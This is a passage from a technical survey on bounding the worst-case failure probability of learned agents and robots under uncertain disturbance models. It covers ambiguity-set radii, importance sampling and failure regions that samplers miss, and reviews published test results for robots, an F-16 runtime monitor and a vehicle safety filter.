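The engineer has the same knowledge in every row. Someone who fully trusted the normal family could skip the ball and compute the failure probability at the upper limit for the mean, which also takes 17 readings. A Kullback-Leibler ball calibrated on those 17 readings has a radius of 0.11 and gives q = 0.013. It reduces "normal with an uncertain mean" to a single number, the radius, and so includes every other distribution within that divergence. The order-infinity and Rényi sets keep most of the information because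 they exclude models that add a heavy tail. For total variation and order-1 Wasserstein balls, the number of readings needed grows like 1/p², because the distance to a shifted mean falls only like 1/√n while the permitted radius falls roughly like p.

If the standard deviation is also unknown, the engineer needs more readings, about 200, to keep the upper limit on the failure probability at ten in a million. That is still far fewer than 137,000, but the entire reduction comes from assuming that the normal curve holds out to nearly 5 standard deviations. A sensor with one wide glitch in 10,000 readings would almost certainly pass any test of normality on 200 readings.

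Without an assumption about the tail, every method needs on the order of 1/p readings to show that the failure probability is below p. After n readings without a failure, a model that fails with probability 3/n is still consistent with the data at the 95 percent level, so establishing a limit of ten in a million takes about 300,000 readings.

These counts can be less discouraging than they look, because disturbance readings are often much easier to collect than failure data. To show directly that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 episodes, a company would need about 300,000 field episodes without a failure, and would need to start again after changing the agent. A sensor that reports ten times a second produces 137,000 readings in under four hours. It can be on any vehicle, with a human driving, and the same data can be used for every later version of the agent. However, readings a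 tenth of a second apart are rarely independent, and a fixed mounting error provides only one observation per sensor. In longer episodes, the divergence also adds up across steps. With 1,000 independent steps, each step may use only a thousandth of the radius, and the count rises to 137 million readings, or 137,000 episodes of data, which is about half of what direct testing needs.

A larger saving is possible when many small inputs combine to cause a failure, because N recordings of one input can stand in for all of them. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* gives a rough requirement for a sum of n exponential inputs:

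N > n^( 1 + √(2 log(1/p)/n) )

For ten inputs and p of one in 100,000, this is about 330 recordings, hundreds of times fewer than 1/p. In the paper's simulations of that case, 1,000 recordings of a light-tailed input gave estimates scattered around the truth, and 100,000 brought most of them within 50 percent of it. With power-law inputs, 100,000 recordings still gave estimates far too low, and a million worked about as well as 1,000 had for the light-tailed input. The paper calls this part of its analysis intuitive and not fully rigorous. The analysis also concerns the plain estimate, so it justifies trusting the recordings for such a sum but does not shrink a ball around them.

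### Named alternatives

When data are scarce, an engineer can set the radius by the distance to particular rival models, such as one based on a competing noise formula, a second sensor or measurements from another season. The radius then has a meaning that others can discuss. Heinlein and colleagues did this by looking for the smallest ball containing 25 normal distributions.

Suppose the alternative is the earlier sensor with a standard deviation of 1.1. It lies at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0097 and fails 7.8 times in a million, while the bound for a ball of that radius is about 1,530 in a million. If this second sensor is the only concern, running the simulator with its noise is enough to estimate the failure probability, and the ball is unnecessary. The ball also covers other models, but only those no farther away than the second sensor, and nothing about that sensor implies that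 the real error is that small.

A divergence also does not indicate whether an alternative makes failure more or less likely. A quieter sensor, with a standard deviation of 0.9, fails only about 6 times in 100 million. Its divergence from the nominal model is 0.0104, slightly more than that of the noisier sensor, so adding it to the list of alternatives raises the bound to about 1,620 in a million.

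The ball is more informative when the engineer can say which variable shifts. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure how sensitive a statistical result is to shifts in a chosen variable as well as to shifts of any kind. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) defines a shift in one variable as a change in that variable's distribution that leaves the conditional distribution of everything else given that variable fixed.

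The idea can greatly tighten a bound on failure probability. Suppose it rains in 10 percent of episodes, the agent fails only in rain, and p is one in a million. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.005 on the frequency of rain allows that frequency to rise to 13.1 percent, which gives q = 1.3 in a million instead of 870 in a million. Even if it always rained, the agent would fail in only ten of every million episodes. The restriction is justified for a move to a wetter city with the same vehicles. It is not justified if rain there is also heavier, because the disturbances on a rainy day would then have a different distribution.

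### Measuring the gap between simulator and field

The most direct approach is to record disturbances in the field, estimate the divergence between their distribution and the simulator's, and use that estimate as the radius. A coverage guarantee requires an upper confidence limit on the divergence, but for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, no finite sample can provide one without assumptions about the distribution.

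Let Q be the field distribution, and let Q′ be the same distribution with one reading in a million replaced at random by a value that the nominal model P rules out. The divergence of Q′ from P is infinite. A sample of 1,000 readings from Q′ has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no replacements, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample from Q. A 95 percent upper confidence limit on the divergence from P that is valid for every distribution must be infinite for at least 95 percent of samples from Q′, and therefore for at least 94.9 percent of samples from Q. Because the replacements can be made as rare as one likes, the figure for Q must in fact be at least 95 percent, even when the simulator is perfect and Q equals P. If P gives the replacement value a tiny positive probability, the same construction can make the divergence as large as one likes.

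Field data can give a lower limit on the divergence. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a distribution-free lower limit on the divergence of a known distribution from a sampled one cannot reliably exceed about log N, where N is the number of readings. For 1,000 readings this is 6.9, which is far above a radius of 0.005. Field data can therefore show that a radius this small is too small, but not that any radius is large enough.

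An assumption about the tail restores the upper limit. The engineer can assume a parametric family, a cap on the likelihood ratio, or a short list of outcomes, none of them too rare. The Wasserstein distance also requires an assumption, because one reading in a million could lie arbitrarily far away. Chaouach and colleagues list the usual assumptions: a bounded range, a known rate of tail decay, or a limit on the moments.

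### The largest tolerable radius

One can start from the requirement instead of a preset radius, and calculate how far the disturbance model can move before some model in the ball violates it. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) defines a system's stability as the smallest Kullback-Leibler shift that pushes its average cost past a chosen threshold. The paper describes this as easier to interpret than a preset radius, since people can usually say what level of performance they would not accept. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) makes the same point and discusses the measure alongside Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value. The s-value is exp(−D), where D is the smallest divergence that brings an estimated parameter to zero and so puts its sign in doubt. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough.

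If the permitted failure probability b is above p, the tolerable Kullback-Leibler radius is the left-hand side of the two-outcome equation at q = b. When b is ten in a million and p is one in a million, the radius is again 0.000014, or 0.999986 on the s-value scale. Almost any strict requirement on a rare failure looks unstable by this measure. The tolerable radius depends on the agent only through p, so reporting it alongside p adds no information.

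A Wasserstein radius does add information. At order infinity, q stays within ten in a million up to a radius of 0.49 for the agent that fails above 4.753, but only up to 0.000011 for the agent with the same p that fails only in a narrow band around zero. An engineer can compare these radii with the errors listed on a data sheet. The first agent still meets the requirement if every reading has an unmodelled error of up to 0.49, while rounding in the fifth decimal place could make the second violate it.

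The reversed question lets readers apply their own views of the disturbances to one published number. Someone still has to argue from evidence that the true model lies within 0.49 of the nominal one, which involves the same obstacles as choosing the radius in advance.

### Trade-off curves and validation

Much of the work on distributionally robust optimization concerns decisions, such as how much stock to order, and tunes the radius to improve those decisions. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) gives two reasons for abandoning the theoretical radius: its formulas contain unknown constants, and it is typically too conservative even when the constants are known. The paper instead chooses the radius by cross-validation, making decisions with part of the data and picking the radius whose decisions perform best on the rest. This criterion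 can't choose a radius for testing a finished agent, because there is no decision to improve.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) object to choosing the radius by cross-validation, which considers only average cost, or by a fixed confidence level. They see no reason why a 95 percent level should lead to good decisions, and cite evidence that 42 percent works in many applications. In their method, the designer solves the robust problem at many radii and plots each solution's average cost under the nominal model against its worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which worst-case expected cost rises as the radius increases from zero. The designer then picks a point on the curve, for instance where accepting slightly more average cost would no longer reduce the sensitivity much.

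For smooth f-divergences, the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the cost. For the failure indicator, this is √(p(1 − p)), which again depends only on p. When failures are rare, lowering p lowers both the average and the sensitivity, so there is no trade-off between them. There is still a trade-off if the designer plots failures against another quantity, such as the travel time a truck loses by keeping a longer gap.

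The sensitivity also gives a poor estimate of q at ordinary radii. For a small Kullback-Leibler ball, the estimate is q ≈ p + √(2rp). In the threshold example with r = 0.005, this gives 101 in a million, while the exact value is 867 in a million. The approximation is accurate only when r is much smaller than p.

Another approach is to check the bound itself against held-out data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses a radius at which the average loss stays below the robust value in at least 90 percent of validation batches. The paper notes that covering these averages is different from covering the true mean or containing the true distribution. When failures are rare, a radius can meet the 90 percent target and still give a bound far below the true failure probability. Suppose p is one in a million, the true failure probability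 is 100 times as high, and each batch has 1,000 rollouts. About 90.5 percent of the batches then contain no failures, so a radius of zero meets that target.

### Computed and tuned radii in 2026

Papers from 2026 on safe planning and control differ on whether to compute or tune the radius. Gracia and colleagues compute it. They write that, to their knowledge, every other sampling-based planner with Wasserstein sets tunes it, probably because a guarantee requires so many samples and so much computation. Their own experiments used 100 million samples for a system with four state variables. In return, every plan that their algorithm accepts meets its collision limit with the stated confidence, provided that the noise is independent from step to step and its range is known.

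Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, also require a radius large enough for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution, but they obtain only part of it from data. The state distribution keeps changing while the controller runs, and the controller observes only one draw from it at each moment, so it cannot sample the same distribution repeatedly. They therefore take the radius for the state from the adaptive layer of *L1-DRAC*, which needs no samples. On-board sensors can observe the obstacles repeatedly, so they compute the obstacle radius with a concentration inequality and add it to the state radius. The proof assumes that obstacles do not react to the vehicle, which is doubtful when the obstacles are other drivers.

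Cherenson and colleagues prove their safety guarantee for a known order-infinity radius and suggest tuning the radius to balance performance against robustness when it is unknown. Tuning is practical for a racing car that must decide within a fraction of a second, and an order-infinity radius at least has a physical meaning that an expert can judge. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* takes an approach between tuning and full coverage. It trains a model to predict the certificate radius, which can be less conservative than full coverage. The predicted radius is valid only for the task the model was trained on, so a new agent or a new definition of failure requires retraining.

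*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) states that the guarantee for any fixed radius holds for every model in the ball, but may not hold for the true distribution if the user chose the radius by a heuristic. The paper suggests using conformal prediction, which sets a limit by ranking past scores, to guide the choice of a starting radius. The 1/p rule also applies to this method, so a conformal limit that a new score exceeds at most once in a million times requires about a million past scores.

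## Estimating the worst-case probability from simulation

Once the ambiguity set and its radius are fixed, the worst-case failure probability q depends on the nominal failure probability p for f-divergence and Rényi sets. For Wasserstein sets, it depends on the distribution of the distance to the nearest failure under the nominal model. Both quantities must be estimated by simulation, so the bound has to account for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the disturbance model.

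### An upper limit on p, then the formula

For an f-divergence set, the engineer runs rollouts under the nominal model, computes an upper confidence limit on p, and substitutes that limit for p in the worst-case formula. The result is an upper confidence limit on the worst-case probability at the same confidence level, because the formula never decreases as p rises.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives an exact upper limit on the failure probability from plain, independent rollouts. After k failures in n rollouts, the limit is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would still have probability at least δ, the permitted error rate. With no failures, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n). It holds for any agent and any simulator.

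The trucking planner had no collisions in 2,000 rollouts, which gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 0.0015 on its collision probability. Allowing for any model in a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.005 around the model of the whole noise sequence raises this limit to 0.0068. So, with 95 percent confidence, the truck collides in at most 0.68 percent of episodes under every model in that ball.

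Vincent and colleagues also allow for a gap between simulator and reality. If the true failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, adding α to the upper confidence limit preserves the confidence level. This is the total variation bound with sampling error included. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot by making its starting position more variable than the simulator assumed, and the widened limits held at the stated confidence level whenever the shift stayed within α. Without the added α, if the simulated failure probability is one in a thousand and the true one is two in a thousand, the 95 percent limit from 2,000 rollouts falls below the true probability 13.5 percent of the time, instead of at most 5 percent.

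Two further sources of error require a higher confidence level for the limit on p. If the radius is estimated from data and has a 2.5 percent chance of being too small, the limit on p must hold with 97.5 percent confidence to leave 95 percent overall. For the truck, this raises the Kullback-Leibler bound to 0.0076. Picking the best of several agents by their simulated results also favours agents that did well by chance. With 100 candidates, Vincent and colleagues' correction reduces the allowed error rate for each agent from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. Zero failures in 2,000 rollouts then give a limit of 0.0038 on p and 0.0114 on q.

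A 5 percent error rate is large compared with the probability of a rare failure. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, consider a cautious analyst who assumes certain failure whenever the confidence limit is wrong. That analyst's estimate of the overall failure probability is at least 5 percent, whatever the simulation finds. They recommend an error rate no larger than p. For an agent that never fails in testing, reducing the error rate from 5 percent to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many rollouts for the same confidence limit.

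### How errors in p affect the bound

The effect of more simulation depends on the ambiguity set. The table shows 95 percent limits after different numbers of rollouts without a failure, using the radii from the threshold example.

| Rollouts | Limit on p | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Chi-square | Rényi, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 0.0068 | 0.0054 | 0.0021 |
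| 200,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.040 | 0.0014 | 0.00040 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.040 | 0.00067 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Running 10,000 times as many rollouts lowers the Rényi bound by a factor of about 8,000, the chi-square bound by a factor of 140 and the Kullback-Leibler bound by a factor of 10. The total variation bound hardly changes.

Small errors follow the same pattern. For rare failures the chi-square bound is close to √(rp), so a 10 percent error in p becomes an error of about 5 percent in q. For a Kullback-Leibler ball, the relative error in p is multiplied by

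(1 − 1/c) / log c

where c is the inflation factor q/p. In the threshold example c is 867 and the multiplier is 0.15, so a 10 percent error in p shifts q by 1.5 percent. Even doubling p raises q by only 11 percent. The multiplier is 0.72 when c is 2 and approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, so precision in p matters again once the engineer can justify a very small radius.

Ahn, Juneja and colleagues estimate that measuring p to within 10 percent takes roughly 480/p plain samples. For p of one in a million, that would take about 700 years at the speed of the truck simulation. With a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.005, such precision would barely change the bound, because even halving p lowers it by only 9 percent. Halving the radius lowers it by 44 percent, so evidence about the disturbances is more useful than further rollouts.

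Importance sampling can give a more precise estimate when that precision is useful. The simulator draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common. Each failing rollout is then weighted by its nominal density divided by its sampling density, and every other rollout gets zero weight. The average weight over all rollouts estimates p. The confidence limit for this estimate usually comes from a normal approximation, so it is not exact, unlike the limit for plain rollouts.

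An engineer could also estimate p by fitting a tail curve to the worst safety margins and extrapolating, but this shortcut is less attractive. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues find that, for heavy-tailed quantities, a widely used fitting method needs more samples than plain counting when p is around one in a million or larger, even if the true tail belongs to the fitted family.

### An algorithm for Wasserstein balls

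For an order-2 Wasserstein ball, the worst-case probability q is the nominal probability of the failure set F widened by a distance u. This u is the distance at which moving the disturbances within u of F into F uses up the budget r². A simulation must estimate u and then the probability of the widened set. Ahn, Chen and Zheng use a single batch of random numbers for both.

Their nominal model is standard normal in any number of dimensions. They rotate the axes so that the nearest failing disturbance lies on the first axis, at distance c from the origin. If F is convex, everything within u of it lies beyond b = c − u on that axis, and the algorithm samples only there:

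X₁ = b + Y/b

Here Y is a standard exponential variable, and the other coordinates keep their standard normal distribution. The likelihood ratio of the nominal model to this sampling distribution is

L = exp( −Y²/(2b²) − b²/2 ) / ( b√(2π) )

Only the term Y²/(2b²) varies from draw to draw, and it shrinks as b grows. Every weight is therefore close to the nominal probability that X₁ exceeds b, so no single draw can dominate the average.

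The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw Y and the other coordinates N times, once and for all.
2. For a trial value of u, place the draws using the formula for X₁ and compute each one's distance d to F and its weight L.
3. Average d²L, counting draws with d greater than u as zero. This estimates the transport cost.
4. Repeat with other values of u to find the smallest one at which the estimated cost exceeds r².
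5. At that u, average L in the same way. The result estimates q.

The search over u reuses the same random draws and recalculates only the distances. Reusing the draws also cancels part of the error. If a batch overestimates the transport cost, the search stops at a smaller u, which offsets the batch's tendency to overestimate the probability. The formula for the estimator's variance multiplies each weight by 1 − d²/u², so draws near the edge of the widened set add almost nothing to the variance.

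In the threshold example at radius 0.1, 1,000 draws give q = 0.0033 with a standard error of about half a percent. Only about three of 1,000 draws from the nominal model would land in the widened set.

Ahn, Chen and Zheng prove that the relative error goes to zero as failures get rarer. With N fixed and large, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/(c(c − u)) as F moves away from the origin. The relative error of plain sampling instead grows like 1/√q.

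Their tests compare the algorithm with plain sampling and with exponential twisting, a classical form of importance sampling. For a normal model, exponential twisting moves the mean towards the failures. Each method used ten million draws per run for the wedge-shaped failure set whose tip is 5 units from the origin.

| Method | Relative error of q, 95% | Time per run | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
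|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 19.91% | 13 s | 1 |
| Exponential twisting | 0.07% | 112 s | 9,107 |
| Ahn, Chen and Zheng | 0.04% | 116 s | 24,978 |

Most of the gain comes from sampling near the failures, which exponential twisting also does. The new algorithm is 2.7 times as efficient as twisting here, and about 1.6 times as efficient in the rarest case of a second test, which uses a portfolio of options on five assets. Its main advantage is a proven performance guarantee, since twisting has no comparable guarantee on these problems.

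The normality assumption is fairly flexible. A linear change of variables lets the method handle every normal model, and Ahn, Chen and Zheng expect the method to extend to other elliptical distributions, although they have not verified its efficiency there. Requiring the failure set to be convex is much more restrictive, and they leave non-convex sets to future work.

If a failure set is convex, the average of any two failing disturbance sequences also fails. Suppose a drone hits the left wall of a corridor under one sequence of gusts and the right wall under the mirror image. The average of the two is still air, in which the drone flies safely, so its failure set is not convex. A learned agent can fail in many unrelated ways. Warner and colleagues clustered 300 collisions that one of their guided searches had produced for the truck planner, and found three distinct patterns of noise. Separate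 clusters make convexity hard to assume, although they do not prove that a set is non-convex. The algorithm also requires the distance from each draw to F, which a rollout of a neural policy does not provide.

If F has a second part on the far side of the origin, the algorithm never samples near it. The resulting error can be small. For an agent that fails beyond 4.753 in either direction, the algorithm would sample only one side and return 0.0033, while the exact worst case is 0.0039. The error is small here because the two sides share one transport budget, and the algorithm uses all of it on the side it samples. The error is larger if the missed part is the closer one.

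### Reweighting rollouts that already exist

Glasserman and Xu's robust Monte Carlo estimates a worst case over a Kullback-Leibler ball from ordinary nominal rollouts. Xu (2013), in *Financial Portfolio Risk Management*, describes it as multiplying the result on each simulated path by a likelihood ratio, at almost no extra computing cost. Suppose that N rollouts have losses V₁, …, V_N. For a chosen t > 0, give rollout i the weight

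wᵢ = exp(t Vᵢ) / Σ exp(t Vⱼ)

The weighted average loss Σ wᵢVᵢ estimates the expected loss under a worst-case model, and Σ wᵢ log(N wᵢ) estimates that model's divergence from the nominal one. Raising t until the divergence reaches r gives the worst case over the ball of radius r.

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this calculation reproduces the two-outcome formula, with the observed share of failures in place of p. With 2,000 rollouts and a radius of 0.005, it gives 0.0041 if one rollout fails and 0 if none do. The reweighted value is only an estimate, so a bound on q still requires the upper confidence limit on p.

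The method is more useful for graded losses, such as impact speed. The weights also show which disturbances the worst-case model makes more likely. In a credit-risk example, Xu fitted the usual parameters to the worst-case model and found that the refitted model gave a lower loss probability, so varying the parameters alone would have understated the risk. Feng's *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) extends the approach to any f-divergence and to losses that depend on a whole path, as the loss in a rollout usually does.

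Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few rollouts carry most of the weight. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates a known rule that roughly exp(D) rollouts are enough, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. For a sensor bias of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps, D is 5, so about 150 rollouts are enough for ordinary averages. For 3,000 steps, D is 15 and the number rises to 3.3 million.

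When the goal is to estimate a failure probability, the target distribution contains only failing sequences. Under the worst Kullback-Leibler model, the target distribution's divergence from the nominal model is log(1/p), so the rule gives 1/p rollouts. Reweighting therefore does not reduce the number of nominal rollouts needed to learn about a rare failure.

The variance of the weights can be misleading. If the true disturbance is normal with twice the nominal variance, D is only 0.15, but the variance of the likelihood ratio is infinite. A sample may show moderate weights for a long time before one enormous weight appears, and until then the standard error computed from it looks reassuringly small. Similarly, when losses are heavy-tailed, the worst-case expected loss can be infinite, but reweighting a finite sample always gives a finite estimate. For such cases, Xu replaces the Kullback-Leibler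 divergence with an α-divergence, based on a power of the likelihood ratio.

### Failure regions that the sampler misses

Importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is far too low. Suppose an agent fails when a standard normal disturbance is above 4.753 or below −4. Its nominal failure probability is 33 in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the lower region. If an engineer knows only about the upper region and samples from a normal distribution centred at 4.753, the chance that any one draw lands below −4 is about one in a billion billion. Ten thousand draws will therefore give an estimate of about one in a million, with an apparent standard error of 2 percent.

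Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version of this example. The estimator is unbiased because an extremely rare draw in the missed region would carry a very large weight. But with any realistic number of draws, the estimate settles near the probability of the known region, and its measured relative error stays small. They warn that two popular general-purpose methods carry the same risk. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits a sampling distribution to the most dangerous draws so far, and multilevel splitting restarts simulations from the rollouts that came closest to failure. Either method can concentrate on one region and leave another unexplored.

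The worst-case formula inherits the error:

| Ambiguity set | q from the estimate of 1 in a million | q from the true p of 33 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 870 in a million | 1,690 in a million |
| Chi-square | 101 in a million | 606 in a million |
| Rényi, all orders | 1.7 in a million | 51 in a million |

The Rényi figure of 1.7 in a million is below even the nominal failure probability. The Kullback-Leibler figure is half of what it should be, and it comes that close only because the bound is loose, which gives no guarantee. If the missed region had a probability of 1 percent, the reported 870 in a million would also be far too low. The radius doesn't cover a missed region, because it allows for errors in how probable the disturbances are, not in which of them cause failure.

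The truck study shows that two searches can find different failures in the same planner. Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing was prone to mode collapse, meaning that its collisions all followed a similar pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied and more probable collisions. The log-probability of the noise averaged −2,870 in the collisions from adaptive stress testing and −1,491 in those from diffusion-based sampling, although these values are sums over each rollout and so also depend on its length. An importance sampler built only around the pattern from adaptive stress testing could easily miss the more probable collisions.

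For a convex failure set and a normal nominal model, the sampling distribution needs only one centre, the most probable failing disturbance. Other sets may need several centres, which Arief and colleagues call dominating points, and the sampling distribution must include all of them. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) therefore proposes "coverage-first" sampling instead of fitting the sampling distribution by minimising a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Better coverage makes missing a failure region less likely, but sampling alone cannot prove that none was missed.

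Plain rollouts can bound the probability of failures that a guided search missed. If 2,000 plain rollouts produce no failure outside the known region, the total probability of all unknown failure regions is at most 0.0018 with 97.5 percent confidence. The engineer can add this bound to an upper bound for the known region and put the sum into the worst-case formula. Even if importance sampling measures the known region very precisely, the sum cannot fall below 0.0018 without more plain rollouts or an assumption about F.

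Arief and colleagues assume that if a disturbance causes failure, so does every disturbance that is at least as large in each coordinate. A disturbance must then be safe if it is no larger in any coordinate than one already found safe. They train a neural network to classify disturbances as safe or failing, then shift its decision threshold until it labels as safe only disturbances that this rule proves safe. The region labelled as failing therefore contains all of F. Importance sampling that uses every dominating point of this larger region estimates an upper bound on p, which is all the f-divergence formula needs. A poor classifier makes the bound looser but does not invalidate it. The larger region also gives an upper bound on the worst-case probability over a Wasserstein ball, because no disturbance is farther from it than from F.

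The assumption suits a wall that collapses under any load above its limit, but it is doubtful for an agent that responds to what it senses. A planner may follow a position reading that is wrong by 2 metres but reject one that is wrong by 20 metres as a sensor fault, so only the smaller error causes a collision.

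## What a bound certifies about a learned agent

A worst-case failure probability of q means that, if the true disturbance model lies in the ambiguity set, a fixed policy fails with probability at most q in the simulator used and under the chosen definition of failure. The policy is the trained rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. If q is estimated from sampled rollouts, the bound also needs a confidence level.

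A proof shows only that the conclusion holds if the condition does. If the condition is false, the true failure probability may be above or below q. In the threshold example, the Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.005 gives q = 870 in a million. A sensor whose mean has shifted by 0.2 lies outside that ball, at a divergence of 0.02, but the agent using it fails only 2.6 times in a million. A sensor that draws one reading in 100 from a normal distribution with standard deviation 5 also lies outside the ball, and the agent using it fails about 1,700 times in a million.

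### Robots in new surroundings

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) use N example environments to learn a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws the one it uses. The environment, such as the layout of obstacles in a room, serves as the disturbance. They bound the failure rate in new environments, averaged over the policies the robot might draw, so a particular policy may do worse. Their first version, from 2018, assumed that the new environments come from the same distribution as the examples, but the 2020 version allows a shift of limited f-divergence.

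Because the same environments select the policies and test them, the observed failure rate ĉ tends to be too low. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, corrects for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure rate c on the training distribution satisfies

kl(ĉ‖c) ≤ ( K + log(2√N/δ) ) / N

Here kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, and K is the divergence of the learned distribution over policies from one fixed before seeing the data. The largest c that satisfies the inequality then replaces p in the two-outcome equation:

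kl(q‖c) = r

The upper root q bounds the failure rate under every shift with a divergence of at most r.

In the simulated test, a wheeled robot with a depth sensor drove for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders, and any collision counted as a failure. The policies were simple rules for steering away from nearby obstacles. The cylinders' radii were 0.11 metres larger on average in the test environments than in training, and the divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the bound on the failure rate was 19.7 percent, while the robot failed in about 8.2 percent of test environments.

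More training data would close little of that gap. Policies learned without allowing for a shift failed in about 5.4 percent of environments from the training distribution. Even if unlimited data had confirmed that figure exactly, the two-outcome equation would give a bound of 16.7 percent. At the same radius, a policy that fails once in a million training environments would still get a bound of 1 percent.

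Majumdar and colleagues knew the radius exactly because they chose both distributions. They also trained a neural network to grasp objects and flew a small drone, but for these they used only the bound that assumes no distribution shift. The bound guaranteed the drone a success rate of at least 88.6 percent, and it avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 flights. Two failures in 20 flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the flights are weak evidence for the guarantee.

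### Allowed shifts as a floor

The total variation bound adds the allowed shift to the failure probability, so no amount of simulation can bring the bound below that shift. Vincent and colleagues tested shifts of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percent on a simulated four-legged robot. The policies in this test were fixed sequences of actions that ignore what the robot observes, although the theorem applies to any policy.

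*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes a runtime monitor that is subject to the same floor. The monitor predicts the rest of a system's path and uses conformal prediction to bound the prediction error, based on the ranked errors of past trajectories. The robust version solves the two-outcome problem in reverse to find a stricter rank, so the error bound remains valid as long as the f-divergence between deployment and the past data stays within a limit.

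Zhao and colleagues' running example is a simulated F-16 that must stay at or above 60 feet. The noise in its altitude has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in deployment, and the allowed total variation shift is 0.142. The permitted failure probability is 20 percent. They repeated the test 50 times, with 2,000 calibration trajectories each time. For the more direct of their two methods, only the robust version reached the required 80 percent coverage.

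If the allowed shift is as large as the permitted failure probability, the limit on the error becomes infinite and the monitor is useless. For smaller shifts, the method needs roughly 1/p calibration trajectories, where p is the nominal failure probability that the worst allowed shift would raise to the permitted one. The F-16 example needs only 17 trajectories. A permitted failure probability of one in a million, with an allowed shift of half that, requires about 2 million. If the shift is instead limited by a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.005, p must be about exp(−5,000), and the required number of trajectories has more than 2,000 digits.

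### A safety filter on three vehicles

At each decision, the safety filter of Cherenson and colleagues considers several times at which the vehicle could hand over to its backup controller and simulates many rollouts for each. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin to certify the worst-case failure probability over an order-infinity Wasserstein ball, and picks the latest handover time for which it can do so.

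They first checked single decisions on a simulated Dubins vehicle, a simple vehicle model with a limited turning rate. The guarantee had to be correct in at least 90 percent of trials, and it was correct in 94 to 100 percent across different radii and permitted failure probabilities. They then ran the vehicle from 25 random starting points past two obstacles to a goal, with a permitted failure probability of 5 percent.

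| Radius | Safe runs out of 25 | Mean time to goal | Share of time under backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 7.52 s | 21% |
| 0.05 | 24 | 7.53 s | 20% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 7.64 s | 21% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 10.11 s | 33% |

The results include the first setting twice, once with 23 safe runs and once with 22, so chance can explain all the differences in safety. A large radius more clearly slowed the vehicle, which took a third longer to reach its goal at a radius of 0.5.

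When they lowered the permitted failure probability to 1 percent, the vehicle stayed under the backup the whole time and never reached its goal, because there were too few rollouts. The filter reserved half of the 1 percent for failures after the backup had taken over, which left 0.5 percent for the manoeuvre itself. With 1,000 rollouts per handover time and a correction for comparing 50 such times, the upper confidence limit is 0.85 percent even if no rollout fails, so the filter could not certify anything at this setting, whatever the radius.

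The other two tests used more realistic vehicles. On a simulated racing circuit with noise taken from recorded laps, the main planner safely completed 38 of 50 half laps without the filter and 46 with it. An F-16 flying low through a narrow canyon safely completed 20 of 50 flights without the filter and 44 with it. The permitted failure probabilities were 10 percent for the car and 5 percent for the aircraft, but these limits apply to each decision, not to a whole run.

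For the car, which had no verified backup, each guarantee covers only the next ten steps, or half a second. A half lap takes about 45 seconds and 900 decisions. Keeping the total failure probability over those decisions below 10 percent would allow each decision a failure probability of about one in 9,000. Certifying that limit would take at least 41,000 rollouts per handover time, instead of the 1,000 used, and the filter would have to run them 20 times a second.

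### Failure levels in the tests

None of these tests comes close to the failure probabilities that matter for a system that seldom fails.

| Study | Failure level | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | bounds from 0.185 to 0.276 | 185,000 to 276,000 |
| Vincent and colleagues | floors from 0.05 to 0.15 | 50,000 to 150,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.2 permitted | 200,000 |
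| Cherenson and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.5 permitted | 10,000 to 500,000 |

The lowest level in the table is 1 percent, which the filter could not certify. At levels of 5 or 20 percent, an f-divergence bound is typically a small multiple of the true failure rate. In the cylinder test, it was 2.4 times the true rate. These results therefore give little idea of how loose the same bounds are for rare failures.

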